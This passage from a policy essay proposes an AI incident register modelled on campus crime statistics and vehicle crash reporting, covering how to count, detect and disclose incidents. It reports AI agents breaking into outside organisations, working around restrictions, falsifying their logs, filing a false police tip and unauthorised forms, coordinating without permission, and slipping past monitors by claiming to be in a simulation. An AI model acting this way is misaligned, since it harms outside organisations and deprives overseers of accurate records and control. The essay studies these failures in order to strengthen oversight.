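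Counting each agent as a separate incident would be a mistake, because the developer decides how many agents to put on a job. 700 agents that each do a small part of a break-in may do no more damage than one agent that does all of it. A company could reduce its total without making anyone safer by using fewer, more capable agents.

Counting individual acts gives equally odd results. Twenty visa applications that nobody processed would count as 20 incidents, while the breach of Hugging Face would count as one. Acts can also be hard to count, as the estimates for RubyGems show, although nobody disputes that there was a single flood of packages.

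If companies counted causes instead, the totals would be too low. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. OpenAI also discusses persistence as a factor in the Hugging Face breach. A company that counted causes could report all the cases of persistence in a year as one incident.

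An episode is a more sensible unit. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that an incident with an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps and actions. They recommend describing the whole path that led to the harmful result. The Clery Act already treats robbery and stalking much like this, and a rule for AI on the same pattern could be:

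1. Everything that one agent does in a single run, or that several agents do while working together, is one incident.
2. Separate runs also form one incident if they affect the same outside organisation and no more than 30 days pass between one run and the next.
3. The incident goes under the most serious category that applies to it.
4. The developer counts it in the year in which it learns of it.
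5. Only the agency that runs the register can remove an incident, and only after investigating it.

The register could classify incidents by stage instead of by the Clery Act's four kinds of campus location. Each entry would show whether the system was in training, under evaluation, in internal use or in a released product. GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover incidents from the first three stages, which account for most of the cases here.

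Applied to the five cases, with two provisional categories, the rule gives a total of six:

| Case | Packages, agents or forms | Incidents under the rule | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | Up to 2,000 packages | 1 | Attack on an outside system |
| Australian health portal | 1 agent | 1 | Attack on an outside system |
| Hugging Face | About 700 agents | 1 | Attack on an outside system |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 1 form | 1 | Unauthorised submission |
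| Visa applications | 20 forms | 2 | Unauthorised submission |
| **Total** | **About 2,700** | **6** | |

The 700 agents were working together, so their attack is one incident, and the break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure is part of it. The Australian agent's failed attempt on the other health agency was part of the same run as its successful one, so it is not a separate incident. The visa applications count as two incidents because the one in May came at least two months before the 19 in August.

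On these figures OpenAI and Anthropic would have three incidents each, but all of OpenAI's are attacks and all of Anthropic's are forms. A register would therefore have to publish the categories next to the total. These five cases are also only some of the year's incidents. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations. It said each of those incidents involved a single instance of Claude, so they would add at least three attacks to its total. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The rule would count those runs as one incident if they fell close enough together.

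The 30-day limit is arbitrary, and a six-month limit would merge the visa applications into one incident. The Clery Act also has arbitrary limits, such as the edge of the campus. It matters more that regulators fix the limit in advance, so that a company cannot choose one that suits it.

The rule works less well for products with millions of users. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 10,000 people in separate conversations. These are separate runs and don't affect the same organisation, so the rule would count 10,000 incidents. A more sensible rule would count the fault once for each year it continued, as colleges do with stalking, and state how many people it affected. But someone would then have to decide which conversations share a fault, and usually only the developer has enough information to do so.

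### Observable events or judgements about risk

The deception category in the state laws requires AI developers to judge whether an incident shows that risk has increased, whereas a college employee can record a burglary without deciding whether the campus is becoming more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong, because officials need incident reports to find out whether risk has increased. If a developer owes a report only once it is sure of the answer, it can avoid reporting by remaining unsure.

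LawAI's proposed amendments to California's law would replace most of this with observable events. A developer would have to report when someone tampered with or copied an unreleased model's weights, or gained access to them without permission. It would also have to report when a model got around its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, and when critical infrastructure was damaged or disrupted. These events would count whether or not any harm followed. Deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage would also count if a model had materially contributed to them in one of the areas of catastrophic risk or through automated AI research.

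LawAI's list would fairly clearly cover the Hugging Face and Australian portal incidents, and probably the RubyGems one. The federal definition leaves out agents that act on an attacker's instructions, but LawAI's list includes an autonomous cyberattack regardless of who started it, just as a college counts a burglary regardless of who committed it.

It is less clear whether the visa applications would count, because a web form that fails to load is not obviously one of the developer's controls. The false tip would probably not count. A further category for unintended submissions to outside organisations would cover both. The developer would still have to judge what it had intended, but that is far easier than judging whether the probability of a catastrophe has materially increased.

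The law could reasonably leave some room for judgement, because any list written in 2026 will omit failures that nobody has yet seen, and those may be the most informative. Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. LawAI includes a catch-all for any other incident that the developer believes bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. This wording spares companies from guessing what a court might think but makes the duty hard to enforce, since a company can always say that it did not consider the event important. The catch-all would be useful for inviting reports, but the register's main figures would have to come from the list.

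### Near misses

Under the FBI definitions that colleges use, an attempted burglary counts as a burglary and an attempted robbery as a robbery. If an alarm scares off a burglar before he takes anything, the college still reports a burglary. The Clery Act has in effect always counted some near misses, on the sensible ground that whether a thief succeeds is often a matter of luck.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If the Australian agent had given up after failing at the Institute of Health and Welfare, nobody would have lost any data, yet the attempt would have shown almost as much about how the agent behaved when refused. GovAI's first recommendation is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. Hoefer argues that an accident shows what failed once, while near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses,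 but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

The background to the Hugging Face breach supports them. OpenAI's technical report describes earlier trouble in the same evaluation environment. In May, agents used one of the company's internal systems to communicate with one another in ways OpenAI did not expect, and in early July, agents compromised that system and caused an outage. Neither event appears to have harmed an outsider. Under the federal definition, the July event was arguably a control incident in its own right, and the May communication at least a near miss. A report in May would have given officials and other developers about two months' notice that agents were coordinating without permission, though it is impossible to know whether anyone would have acted on it.

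The main objection to including attempts that safeguards blocked is their number. OpenAI found the Australian breach in a review of billions of runs. If one run in a million contained a blocked attempt, each billion runs would produce a thousand near misses. The true rate could well be higher, since METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A register that listed every blocked attempt would be unreadable. It would also make the company with the most thorough monitoring look the worst.

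The register should separate near misses from incidents and list only the closest near misses individually. A developer might have to describe a near miss if the attempt reached another organisation's systems or if only one safeguard was left to stop it, and give a quarterly total for the rest. Colleges already do something similar with theft, which they record in the daily log but not in the annual figures. The federal agencies have left the design of severity scores for future work, so the register would have to use a simple test like this until they finish.

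A long list will also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification based on the AI methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which would now put most incidents under "other". But if the list is revised often, figures from before and after each change can't be compared. Colleges had this problem when the Department of Education replaced its old categories of forcible and non-forcible sex offences with rape, fondling, incest and statutory rape.

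Categories based on events should last longer than categories based on technology, since breaking into someone else's computer will mean much the same thing whatever kind of model does it. Where new categories are needed, LawAI would let California's Office of Emergency Services add them by regulation, which is much faster than waiting for Congress, as the Clery Act requires. New categories could start on 1 January and leave the old ones unchanged, so each category's figures would stay comparable from year to year. But the three states would have to act together, because they now share one definition word for word. If California alone improved its version, a developer would have to count the same year's events in two ways.

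## How an organisation finds its own incidents

A college or company can count only the incidents it notices, however good its definitions are. Its **detection rate** is the share of all incidents that it notices. If ten burglaries happen on a campus and the college hears about four, its detection rate is 40 per cent, and it will publish a figure of four even if everyone involved is honest.

### How a college hears about a crime

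Suppose a student finds that someone has forced the door of her room and taken her laptop. The burglary reaches the annual security report in four steps:

1. She tells someone at the college, such as the director of her residence hall.
2. The director is a campus security authority, so he passes the report to the office that compiles the statistics, often the campus police.
3. That office asks the other campus security authorities what they have heard, and asks local police for crimes on or beside college property.
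4. It removes duplicates, checks the category and location of each crime, and publishes the totals.

In the survey of students from 1993–94, respondents had reported fewer than a quarter of the crimes they suffered on campus to an authority of any kind. For rape, sexual assault and robbery, the share was closer to a fifth. Even a college that collected every report would therefore have missed most of the crimes.

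More incidents drop out at the second and third steps. United Educators, which insures schools and colleges, names confusion over who is a campus security authority as a common cause of inaccurate figures. Campus police officers know they are one, but a coach or a housing director may not. The Center for Public Integrity's *Campus sexual assault statistics don't add up* (2009) describes a complaint against Yale for using only police reports. The head of Yale's sexual harassment grievance board began sending in figures in 2007, and said before then "nobody had asked us to compile our reports".

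Licensed mental-health counsellors and pastoral counsellors do not have to report what students tell them, and some colleges stretch this exemption to cover other staff. Other colleges reject reports for different reasons. A prevention programme at West Virginia University documented 46 sexual assaults in one academic year, but the university left them all out of its annual report. Its police chief said the university did not accept anonymous data.

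A gap between a college's official figures and another count does not prove that the college is hiding anything. An advocacy programme at Florida State University recorded 57 sexual offences in 2008, more than double the university's usual official figure, but only nine happened on or near the campus.

The federally funded study *Campus Sexual Assault* (Karjane, Fisher and Cullen, 2002) found that only 36.5 per cent of schools reported their crime statistics in a way fully consistent with the Clery Act, according to the Center for Public Integrity. About 41 per cent of the 2,438 institutions in the sample responded, so the figure is approximate, but the colleges that did not respond were probably no better.

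In 2006, 77 per cent of colleges reported no sexual offences. In 2015, 89 per cent reported no rapes, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *9 in 10 Colleges Reported No Rapes in 2015 Clery Act Stats* (2017). Some of those zeros are surely true, since many colleges are small or have no student housing. But readers can't tell a safe campus from one where victims keep quiet or nobody asks. The University of Massachusetts Amherst was one of only 61 colleges that reported a double-digit number of sexual offences in 2006, and the head of its rape crisis services said it was almost as if the university was penalised for counting correctly.

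### How an AI developer notices an incident

AI developers rely much more on machines. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated detection. Fast classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, check a model's inputs and outputs as it runs. Slower classifiers then examine whatever the fast ones flag. Other monitors periodically search the logs for failures that are hard to spot in real time.

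Organisations still rely on people as well as automated monitors to find incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for ordinary cloud services. The AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0 per cent against 3.8 per cent.

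Sidhu and colleagues take the 38.3 per cent as a sign of systemic gaps in automated monitoring, which seems right. But the figure does not show how many incidents Microsoft missed, because the company's database contains only those that a person or a monitor noticed. Most of the serious ones were slow or failed services, and only 14.5 per cent involved bad output from a model. A monitor that looks for crashes and delays may detect nothing wrong when an AI agent breaks into another company.

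Developers can also search their old logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to begin checking the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs on 23 July, and the company had found all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the logs for about three months before anyone looked.

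That search missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set the search had overlooked. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

Sometimes outsiders notice an incident first. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

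An outsider may see the damage without learning what caused it. During one of its break-ins, Anthropic's model Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it. Yet when Anthropic began its review, it had heard from none of the affected organisations, and the first two it reached had not noticed the activity.

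### Incidents without a witness

Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the company discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called unacceptable. Even if the police had read the tip, they would probably have thought it came from an ordinary witness.

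Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those instructions could therefore have let the tip through.

A campus crime usually has a victim, and the college cannot be sure the victim will stay silent. An incident during internal testing may have no victim and no outside witness. If an agent switches off a monitor inside the developer's network and nothing breaks, the only trace may be in a log that the developer owns and nobody has read. The log may also be unreliable, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified their logs.

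AI developers have one advantage over colleges, which is that a developer that has kept its logs can search them again whenever it learns of a new kind of failure. A college has no comparable record to search for assaults that nobody reported. A developer that is willing to search could eventually detect a much higher share of its incidents than any college does.

### A comparison of two invented companies

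The following example is invented. Company A's agents carry out 2 billion tasks in a year, and it reports 40 incidents. Company B's agents carry out 0.2 billion tasks, and it reports 8. Company A detects 80 per cent of its incidents and Company B only 20 per cent. Dividing the reported incidents by the detection rate gives the number that actually happened:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
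| Agent tasks | 2 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 40 |
| Reported incidents per billion tasks | 20 | 40 |
| Actual incidents per billion tasks | 25 | 200 |

Company A reports five times as many incidents as Company B. Relative to usage, Company B reports twice as many, and its actual rate is eight times Company A's. If Company B improved its monitoring to Company A's level, it would report 32 incidents instead of 8, and the press would say its incidents had quadrupled, even though its agents were no more dangerous than before.

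### Figures to publish beside each count

A register would need to publish a usage figure alongside every incident count. This is easier for colleges, because their enrolments are public and anyone can calculate the number of crimes per student. An AI company could choose among several measures of usage. Anthropic's first search found one break-in per 47,000 evaluation runs, while its wider search found one per 120 million transcripts. Both figures are correct, but the wider search included a lot of activity that was unlikely to produce a break-in.

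The register should therefore set the measure of usage in advance and require separate figures for training, evaluation, internal use and released products. Hours of agent activity may be a better measure than the number of tasks, because tasks vary widely in length. The runs in Anthropic's four break-ins each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, while an agent can look up a train time in seconds.

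The detection rate is harder to establish, because nobody has a list of the incidents a company missed. Researchers estimate it for colleges by surveying students confidentially about crimes. A developer could plant staged incidents among its real logs and see how many its monitors and reviewers found. If they found 60 out of 100, the detection rate for incidents of that kind would be about 60 per cent.

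Anthropic did something similar when it tested newer monitors on its first three break-ins. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack. Claude repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led those monitors to classify the attack as causing no real harm. Crude staged incidents might not have exposed that weakness. They can imitate only failures someone has thought of, so they will tend to overstate the detection rate.

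An organisation can also check a search by repeating it with a different method. Anthropic's first search found three of the four break-ins now known, but both searches may have missed others.

A developer would also have a reason to exaggerate its detection rate. If Company B claimed 80 per cent, readers would estimate that it had 10 incidents instead of 40. It would be safer to publish the evidence behind the estimate, preferably from tests that outside assessors had run. Beside each count, the register could show:

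- usage at the stage where the incidents happened;
- the share of that activity that the developer monitored;
- the results of tests with staged incidents;
- how many incidents came from monitors, log reviews, staff and outsiders;
- the dates on which each incident happened and the developer discovered it.

Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template already asks for the start, end and detection dates. Knowing the sources of the reports would be useful because a company that learns of most incidents from outsiders probably has poor monitoring. Readers would still have to be careful with small numbers, since a company that averages eight reports a year could easily have five one year and twelve the next.

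### The incentive not to look

Company B's low detection rate might be due to carelessness, or it might be deliberate. A company that does not look for incidents will have few to report. Unlike a company that conceals known incidents, it can truthfully say that it knew of none.

California's law requires large frontier developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries cover only the assessments they choose to carry out. LawAI points out that a developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. It proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they gain nothing from wilful blindness.

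A legal duty to count incidents would also make it easier to get answers from companies. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment in which it was supposed to run. Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that the company's reply had not addressed the question. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company withheld a number or had never counted. If the law required developers to keep count, a developer that gave no number would be withholding it.

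Regulators would need to specify some of what "reasonable" requires, or each developer would decide for itself how much to look. They could require live monitoring of any agent that can reach the internet or that runs without the usual safeguards. They could also require every developer to search its logs when another developer discloses a new kind of failure. Anthropic did this voluntarily in July and had its first results within a day, so the burden seems modest.

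Developers could also copy the campus security authority. The law would name the roles, such as engineers who run evaluations, customer support staff and outside testing partners, whose knowledge of an incident obliges the company to count it. A central office would ask each of them about incidents every quarter and keep the answers, even when nothing had happened. Otherwise a support team, like Yale's grievance board, could hold reports that nobody had asked for.

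### Keeping the evidence

A developer can search only the logs it has kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback turned off both the safeguard that blocked dangerous requests and the logging of flagged requests. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Claude through those platforms. Anyone who later wanted to find the dangerous requests had to search the raw transcripts. A minimum logging rule should therefore require a developer to keep logging when it turns a safeguard off, since that is when the records are most likely to matter.

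Those records have to show more than the model's final answer. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of what users and agents did, any changes to an agent's task or permissions, and the company's decisions about safeguards. Hoefer notes that the voluntary federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs. Such logs would help with agents that falsify their records.

LawAI would require developers to keep the evidence of an incident for five years. This is sensible but does not go far enough, because it protects evidence only once someone knows there has been an incident. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, and deleting ordinary logs after six months would have destroyed the evidence.

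Keeping all logs for years would create a privacy problem, since customers tell chatbots about their health, their work and their marriages. Removing names does not fully solve it, because attackers can sometimes work out whom the remaining data describes. The rule could instead have developers keep training and evaluation logs for several years, as these contain few customer conversations, and delete logs of ordinary customer use much sooner. This would make some product failures impossible to investigate later, but it would preserve evidence of the incidents least likely to have an outside witness.

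### Reports from outside the company

A student who distrusts the college can report a crime to local police, and the crime can still appear in the college's count. An AI register could also let affected organisations, researchers and members of the public report incidents directly to the agency that runs it. The agency would then ask the developer whether it already knew about the incident. Over time, the share of these incidents that the developer had already found would give another estimate of its detection rate.

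Many of these reports would be vague. The owner of a hacked website may know only that strange traffic arrived one night. Sidhu and colleagues found little research on how to help people with limited technical knowledge report AI incidents. The form should require these people to describe only what they saw and when, and the agency should identify the model. Developers could help by giving the agency a list of the network addresses that their test systems use.

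An outside channel would be less useful for incidents that never leave the developer's network. Only employees and outside partners with access could report those, so the channel would have to accept reports from them too.

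## Why a competing company has more reason to under-report

Colleges compete for applicants and donors, and a high crime figure can drive both away. This gives colleges reasons for **under-reporting**, which means publishing fewer incidents than an organisation knows of, or would know of if it looked. An AI company has stronger reasons, because it usually has more to lose from an honest report and outsiders are less likely to catch a dishonest one.

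### Reporting a fault in one's own product

People the college does not control commit most of the crimes in its annual security report. Readers may blame the college for a broken lock, but they don't think it committed the burglary. When OpenAI reported the breach of Hugging Face, however, it was describing what its own agents had done. A business about to give a similar agent access to its email would have good reason to reconsider.

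A useful AI incident report also has to explain what went wrong, whereas Clery Act statistics are only numbers. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record which safeguards failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. These details would help another developer prevent the same failure, but they would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove a case.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes two policy specialists who disagree about the risk of litigation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that reporting could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that has called for a national incident database, argued that a properly designed system would reduce the risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements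 could show a court that it had acted reasonably. Her argument works for a company that fixes the fault, but one that reports the same fault three times has documented its own negligence, and its lawyers will presumably advise it to write as little as possible.

Reports can also reveal technical secrets, and colleges have few of these to protect. Competitors learned from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach that the company had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A fuller account of a failure might show how a company trains or tests its agents.

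Customers can also leave an AI company faster than students can leave a college. A student who reads a bad crime report after enrolling is unlikely to transfer, but a business that pays for a model by the month can often switch to a competitor within weeks. Only a handful of companies sell the most capable models, so a close rival will get much of the business one loses. Investors may also react to a bad report. Hoefer's article mentions that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

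Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want a register that covers every company. They have much less reason to report alone, because a company that did so would be the only one publishing bad news about itself.

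Fear of punishment also gives companies a reason to under-report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that few are designed both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, a voluntary system run by a regulator will not work if companies expect their reports to lead to fines. A register modelled on the Clery Act would mainly hold companies publicly responsible, so it could not rely on their goodwill. Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act already gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting.

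### When honesty pays

A simple formula shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a company has discovered an incident that nobody outside knows about, and let:

- *R* be the loss from reporting it, in customers, lawsuits and so on;
- *p* be the chance that someone discovers the incident if the company conceals it;
- *F* be the fine for concealing it;
- *m* be how many times worse discovery is than reporting, leaving aside the fine.

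If the company reports, it loses *R* for certain. If it conceals the incident, it loses nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it loses *F* + *mR*. Its expected loss from concealment is therefore *p*(*F* + *mR*), and honesty pays when

*p*(*F* + *mR*) ≥ *R*.

Dividing both sides by *F* + *mR* gives the lowest chance of discovery at which honesty pays. The figures below are illustrative and assume that reporting would cost the company $50 million and that the fine is $1 million:

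| How many times worse discovery is (*m*) | Total loss if discovered | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $51 million | 98% |
| 3 | $151 million | 33% |
| 5 | $251 million | 20% |

A small fine makes almost no difference. Doubling the fine to $2 million lowers the first result only from 98 to 96 per cent. The result depends far more on *m*, which no regulator sets. The value of *m* is high if customers, courts and investors treat a cover-up as much worse than the incident itself, and close to 1 if they care only about the incident.

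An AI company is probably less likely than a college to be caught under-reporting, because incidents inside its own network often have no outside witnesses.

The formula treats each incident separately, although concealment becomes riskier with repetition. If a company hides five incidents, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of coming out, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will, and investigators may then find the others. The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but dozens of engineers may know about an incident, and some may leave for a competitor or talk to a journalist. On the other hand, the executive who decides to conceal an incident may expect to have left before anyone discovers it.

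### Why silence gives so little away

Customers might assume the worst of a company that publishes nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how this assumption could force companies to be open, a process now called **unravelling**.

Suppose five developers had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 incidents last year. Customers know that every developer has counted its incidents and could prove the number, but they don't know which developer had which number. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each had the average, 20. The developers with 0 and 10 incidents had fewer than that, so they publish. The average among the other three is 30, which gives the developer with 20 a reason to publish. The average of the last two is 35, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Only the developer with 40 is still silent, and customers can infer its number.

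No law is needed in this example, but the argument fails if customers are unsure whether a company has anything to publish, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. When a developer says nothing, customers cannot tell whether it is hiding an incident or has not had one.

Suppose each of 100 developers has an 80 per cent chance of an incident, and reporting it would cost the developer between nothing and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. In Dye's model, developers report the incidents that would cost them less than $50 million and hide the rest. On average, 40 developers report an incident, 40 hide one and 20 have nothing to report. The hidden incidents would cost an average of $75 million each to report. Customers and investors mark down each of the 60 silent developers by $50 million, which is the average across that whole group. A developer whose incident would cost $60 million to report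 therefore does better by staying silent.

If the chance of an incident is only 10 per cent, most silent companies have nothing to hide, so the penalty for silence falls to about $5 million. Companies then hide the roughly 95 per cent of incidents that would cost them more than that. A voluntary register would therefore tend to collect the mildest incidents and miss the worst.

The events of July 2026 only partly fit this argument. OpenAI named its models as the source of the Hugging Face breach when others were already looking for the culprit. Anthropic's disclosure is harder to explain, because the first two organisations it contacted had not noticed the break-ins. OpenAI's news may have made people suspicious of every developer. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so it might have expected an especially bad reaction if someone exposed a cover-up. Or its managers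 may simply have thought the affected organisations ought to know.

The law could remove much of the ambiguity about a developer's silence by requiring a signed return every quarter, even when there are no incidents to report. A company that wanted to hide an incident would then have to lie, which is riskier than saying nothing and easier to punish. Under the Clery Act, a college with no robberies already has to publish a zero.

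### A duty on every rival at once

A reporting duty that covers every company also changes how much each one loses by reporting. If only one company reports, customers compare its incident with its rivals' apparently clean records, but under a shared duty they can see that the rivals have incidents too.

Suppose a common duty to report reduces the loss from reporting an incident from $50 million to $10 million. A company caught hiding an incident would stand out among competitors that had reported theirs, so suppose discovery still costs it $150 million plus the $1 million fine. Reporting would then be less expensive than hiding if the chance of discovery were above about 7 per cent, down from 33 per cent. If the $150 million loss also fell to a fifth, the threshold would be 32 per cent, almost as high as before. A common duty therefore helps most when it reduces the loss from reporting without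 also reducing the loss from being caught hiding an incident.

This works only if companies expect their competitors to comply. If a developer believes the others are hiding incidents, it will expect its own honest report to look as bad as before. Early enforcement is therefore especially important, because it shapes what every company expects of the others.

### Evidence from hidden cyberattacks

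Companies that suffer cyberattacks face much the same choice. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that listed US companies disclosed with attacks that companies knew about but withheld until outsiders discovered them. The attacks became public between 2010 and 2015. Share-price changes are relative to the market:

| | Disclosed | Withheld, then discovered |
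|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Share-price change after three days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share-price change after a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Damage as a share of the company's value | 0.62% | 1.81% |

The damage figures are the companies' own, and only 32 of the companies in the table gave one.

After a month, share prices had fallen about five times as far for withheld attacks as for disclosed ones. But companies had withheld the worse attacks, as Dye's model predicts, so prices would probably have fallen further for those attacks even if the companies had disclosed them at once. So *m* is probably less than 5, and a 20 per cent chance of discovery may not be enough to keep companies honest.

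Amir and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they allowed for the damage that companies reported, withholding was still associated with an extra fall of about 2.3 percentage points in the first few days, though the evidence for this was fairly weak. They then used differences between state notification laws, which affect whether a company discloses an attack but presumably not how much damage the attack does. About half the states required companies to notify the attorney general of certain breaches, and companies incorporated there withheld 11.8 per cent of attacks, compared with 19.0 per cent elsewhere. They found no separate penalty for withholding with this test.

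If that is right, *m* is close to 1, and discovery has to be almost certain before a company does better by reporting an attack than by hiding it. The test is inconclusive, however, because its estimates varied widely between the three-day and one-month periods. The sample also leaves out every attack that a company successfully hid, and nobody knows how many there were or whether they were worse than the ones that became public.

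Other results from the study also suggest that companies respond to incentives. Companies that disclosed attacks had an average of 14 financial analysts following them, compared with 10 for those that withheld them, which probably made discovery of an attack more likely. Where top executives held more company stock than was typical, 33 per cent of the attacks in the study had been withheld, compared with 23 per cent where they held less. This is relevant to AI developers, whose senior staff often own valuable shares.

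The researchers also applied Dye's model to the one-month price changes and estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought the chance that one had happened was at least 40 per cent. The estimate is rough because it assumes that all sizes of loss are equally likely.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade their company's shares before disclosing an attack where state law clearly required them to report it. Where disclosure depended more on the managers' own judgement, they tended to trade on what they knew. This is another reason to define AI incidents by observable events instead of by the developer's view of their importance.

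### Car makers that report their own crashes

The closest existing model for an AI register covers automated vehicles. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving their automated systems. Many of the companies are direct competitors, and NHTSA publishes their reports in a database it updates monthly.

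The order covers two kinds of system. An **automated driving system** does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a driverless taxi. A **Level 2 driver assistance system** can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a report if the system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

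A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Makers and operators of these systems must also report many other, less serious crashes by the middle of the following month.

These rules largely avoid the problem with the state AI laws, which require developers to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased. A car company does not have to decide whether its software caused the crash. It also cannot wait to verify the facts, because the deadline runs from the day it receives notice from any source, including a news article, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. An AI law could use the same definition of notice, so that developers would have to report a credible allegation before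 finishing their own investigation.

Complying with the order costs little. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that the 106 companies named in it will file 9,574 reports a year, including updates, at about two hours per report and a total labour cost of roughly $2.4 million. Describing an AI incident with hundreds of agents would take much longer, but writing a short first report need not.

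#### What the public can read

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions the company designed the system for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA tells companies to keep these requests narrow.

Tesla has used all three exceptions on almost every report about its driver assistance systems, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted 99.9 per cent of the written accounts, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted essentially none. Tesla also files about 85 per cent of all driver assistance reports, so most public reports on these systems don't explain what happened. Tesla may have a different policy for driverless taxis, since The Machine Record's *A Tesla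 autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* includes a readable description of a Tesla robotaxi hitting a pothole in Dallas in September 2026.

NHTSA receives the full text of Tesla's crash reports, so Tesla's public redactions are not under-reporting to the regulator. But they put competitors that publish their accounts at a disadvantage, because journalists can describe a Ford crash in more detail than a Tesla crash. A company that sees a rival redact everything without penalty has a reason to do the same. Most large car makers have not, which suggests that the pressure is weaker than one might fear or that they have too few reports to worry about.

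Reporters have recovered some of the missing information. Lambert matches the details that Tesla leaves visible, such as the city, month, vehicle, speed and time, with police records and local news about fatal crashes. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) that an investigation had identified three more of these crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and Tesla had redacted the reasons.

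This method works because a fatal crash leaves a wreck, a police report and usually a local news story. An AI incident register that allowed similar redactions would give reporters much less to work from.

#### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

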